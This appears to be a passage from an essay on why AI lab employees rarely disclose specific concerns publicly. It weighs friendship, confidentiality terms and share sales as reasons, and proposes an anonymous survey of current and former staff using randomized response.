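The last column is nearly empty, so the claims about friendship can't be tested directly from the record. Reporters ask departing researchers how dangerous the technology is, and sometimes what happened to their shares, but seldom who their friends are. Many people would rightly refuse to answer that question.

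Most people who criticized their own company under their own names did so when they left or afterward. A list of public departures would show this pattern regardless of what current employees do, and the many leaks to journalists suggest that plenty of them disclose information. A safer conclusion is that current staff rarely criticize their company under their own names unless many others sign too or a leader has already said something similar. Opposition to Brockman was an exception, since staff challenged him at work and several openly gave money to oppose a group he supported.

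The same people tend to appear together. In April 2025, 12 former OpenAI employees filed a brief supporting Musk's lawsuit over the company's plan to become a more conventional business. Four of them, Hilton, Kokotajlo, Saunders and Wainwright, were among the five former OpenAI employees who had signed "A Right to Warn" by name. If 500 people had left OpenAI by then and each group were chosen at random from them, the expected overlap would be 5 × 12 / 500, or about 0.1 people.

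This doesn't mean they were friends. They shared opinions and a lawyer, Lawrence Lessig, who had helped them both times, and someone who has spoken out once has less to lose by doing it again. Another group of former staff wrote to state officials that month, and the company mentioned in its reply that some of them now worked at Anthropic. According to Fortune, the group answered that none of the former OpenAI employees who signed worked there. Critics who are visibly connected to each other, or to a competitor, are easier to dismiss.

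Researchers could use the names on "Pacing the Frontier" to test whether signatures cluster among people who know each other. Lab staff often publish together, so co-authorship is a rough public measure of who knows whom. If letters spread through personal ties, a researcher whose co-authors signed should be more likely to have signed than a colleague on the same team, with the same seniority, whose co-authors didn't. Ideally, the test would also use the time of each signature to show who signed after whom.

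### Many warnings and few facts

General warnings are much more common in this record than disclosures of specific facts. Coxon, Benton, Adler, Sharma and Hubinger all warned mainly about where the industry was heading. The exceptions include the Bing test, LeCun's account of the Llama 4 results and some of what Saunders told the Senate in September 2024. He said that for long periods, weaknesses in OpenAI's security would have let him or hundreds of other engineers steal its most advanced models. In October 2024, Suchir Balaji, another former OpenAI researcher, publicly argued that the company had broken copyright law in training its models.

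Confidentiality terms are an obvious reason for staff to give general warnings instead of describing specific incidents. Sometimes there may be no incriminating fact to reveal, as Coxon said of his time at Anthropic. Friendship would have the same effect, because a general warning spreads the blame over thousands of people, while an account of a botched test usually involves a particular engineer.

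Anonymous disclosures don't show whether legal risk or personal ties do more to keep staff quiet. The leaked Slack messages and descriptions of unreleased models are fairly specific, so anonymity does seem to let people say more. But it hides a source from both the lab's lawyers and her friends, so either could have kept her quiet. Journalists also tend to publish an anonymous tip only if it contains something new, so vague tips rarely reach readers, and the published ones may be more specific than most.

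A better test would compare concerns covered by the same contract. Researchers could ask staff to describe problems caused by a distant executive and problems caused by their own team, then check whether both kinds became public at the same rate. Nobody has collected such accounts. The disclosures about Brockman's donations and the Pentagon contract involved senior leaders, as one would expect from the federal study of close groups, but leaders' decisions are also more newsworthy.

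### The missing denominator

Nobody can calculate a disclosure rate from these cases, because the number of staff with a concern serious enough to disclose is unknown. Suppose 20 people at the three labs in LinkedIn's count, which have about 26,000 staff, had publicly criticized their employer by name. If 1% of staff had such a concern, the critics would be about 8% of the people who could have spoken. If 20% did, they would be about 0.4%, and the labs would be far less open.

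Comparing people who have many friends at work with people who have few is even harder, because the known cases are people who spoke out. Beri and Baker's sample of whistleblowers had the same limitation, so it couldn't show what keeps others quiet. Mills's sources said that doubts were widespread in late 2026. If so, nearly everyone with doubts keeps them from the public, but that could be because they trust their managers, fear a lawsuit, or like their coworkers.

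### A survey of current and former staff

An anonymous survey of lab staff, modeled on the federal one, would count people who had a concern and said nothing as well as those who spoke up. It should include people who left in the past three years, whom researchers could find through LinkedIn. A survey of current employees alone would miss people who resigned over a concern.

The questions about ties could come before any mention of safety, so that a bad experience didn't color the answers, and they wouldn't need names:

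- Of the five people you would call in a crisis, how many work at your lab, and how many at another one?
- Do you live with a colleague, or is one your partner or relative?
- If you left the company on bad terms, would you also have to move?

Someone who lives with two colleagues and is related to a third could be identified from those answers alone. Whoever ran the survey would therefore have to withhold individual responses from the labs and publish results only for groups of, say, 20 or more.

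Disclosure is the riskiest subject to ask staff about, because an honest yes could end a career. Survey researchers use a method called randomized response for such questions. Each person privately rolls a die before answering whether she has told an outsider something confidential. If she rolls a one she answers yes, if she rolls a six she answers no, and otherwise she tells the truth. Nobody else can tell whether a particular yes is real, but the researchers can estimate the share of people who have disclosed something. If 20% answer yes, about 16.7 percentage points come from the die, and the estimated share is (0.20 − 0.167) / 0.667, or 5%.

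The die protects respondents but makes the results much less precise. Suppose 13,000 of the three labs' staff reply, 10% of them have had a serious concern, and half of those have most of their close friends at work. Each group would then have about 650 people. For a direct question, such as whether they objected to a manager, the margin of error for the difference between the groups would be about 5 percentage points. For disclosure, which uses the die, it would be about 6 points. If 5% of people with few friends at work had disclosed something and 2.5% of people with many had, the survey could not reliably detect the difference.

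A survey of current staff could probably show whether friendship affects internal dissent, but not whether it affects leaks. Former employees would be better sources on disclosure, because many have less to fear and some have already spoken publicly. A survey could ask them when they first became concerned, when they left and when, if ever, they told an outsider. If friendship delays disclosure, people with many friends still at the company should take longer to speak out after leaving than others who signed the same exit terms.

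Researchers should also repeat the survey with the same Anthropic employees, before and after they can sell their shares freely. Companies that have just gone public usually stop staff from selling for several months, so employees' finances change on a known date, while their friendships mostly don't. Comparing the two rounds would show whether people became more willing to speak once their money was safe.
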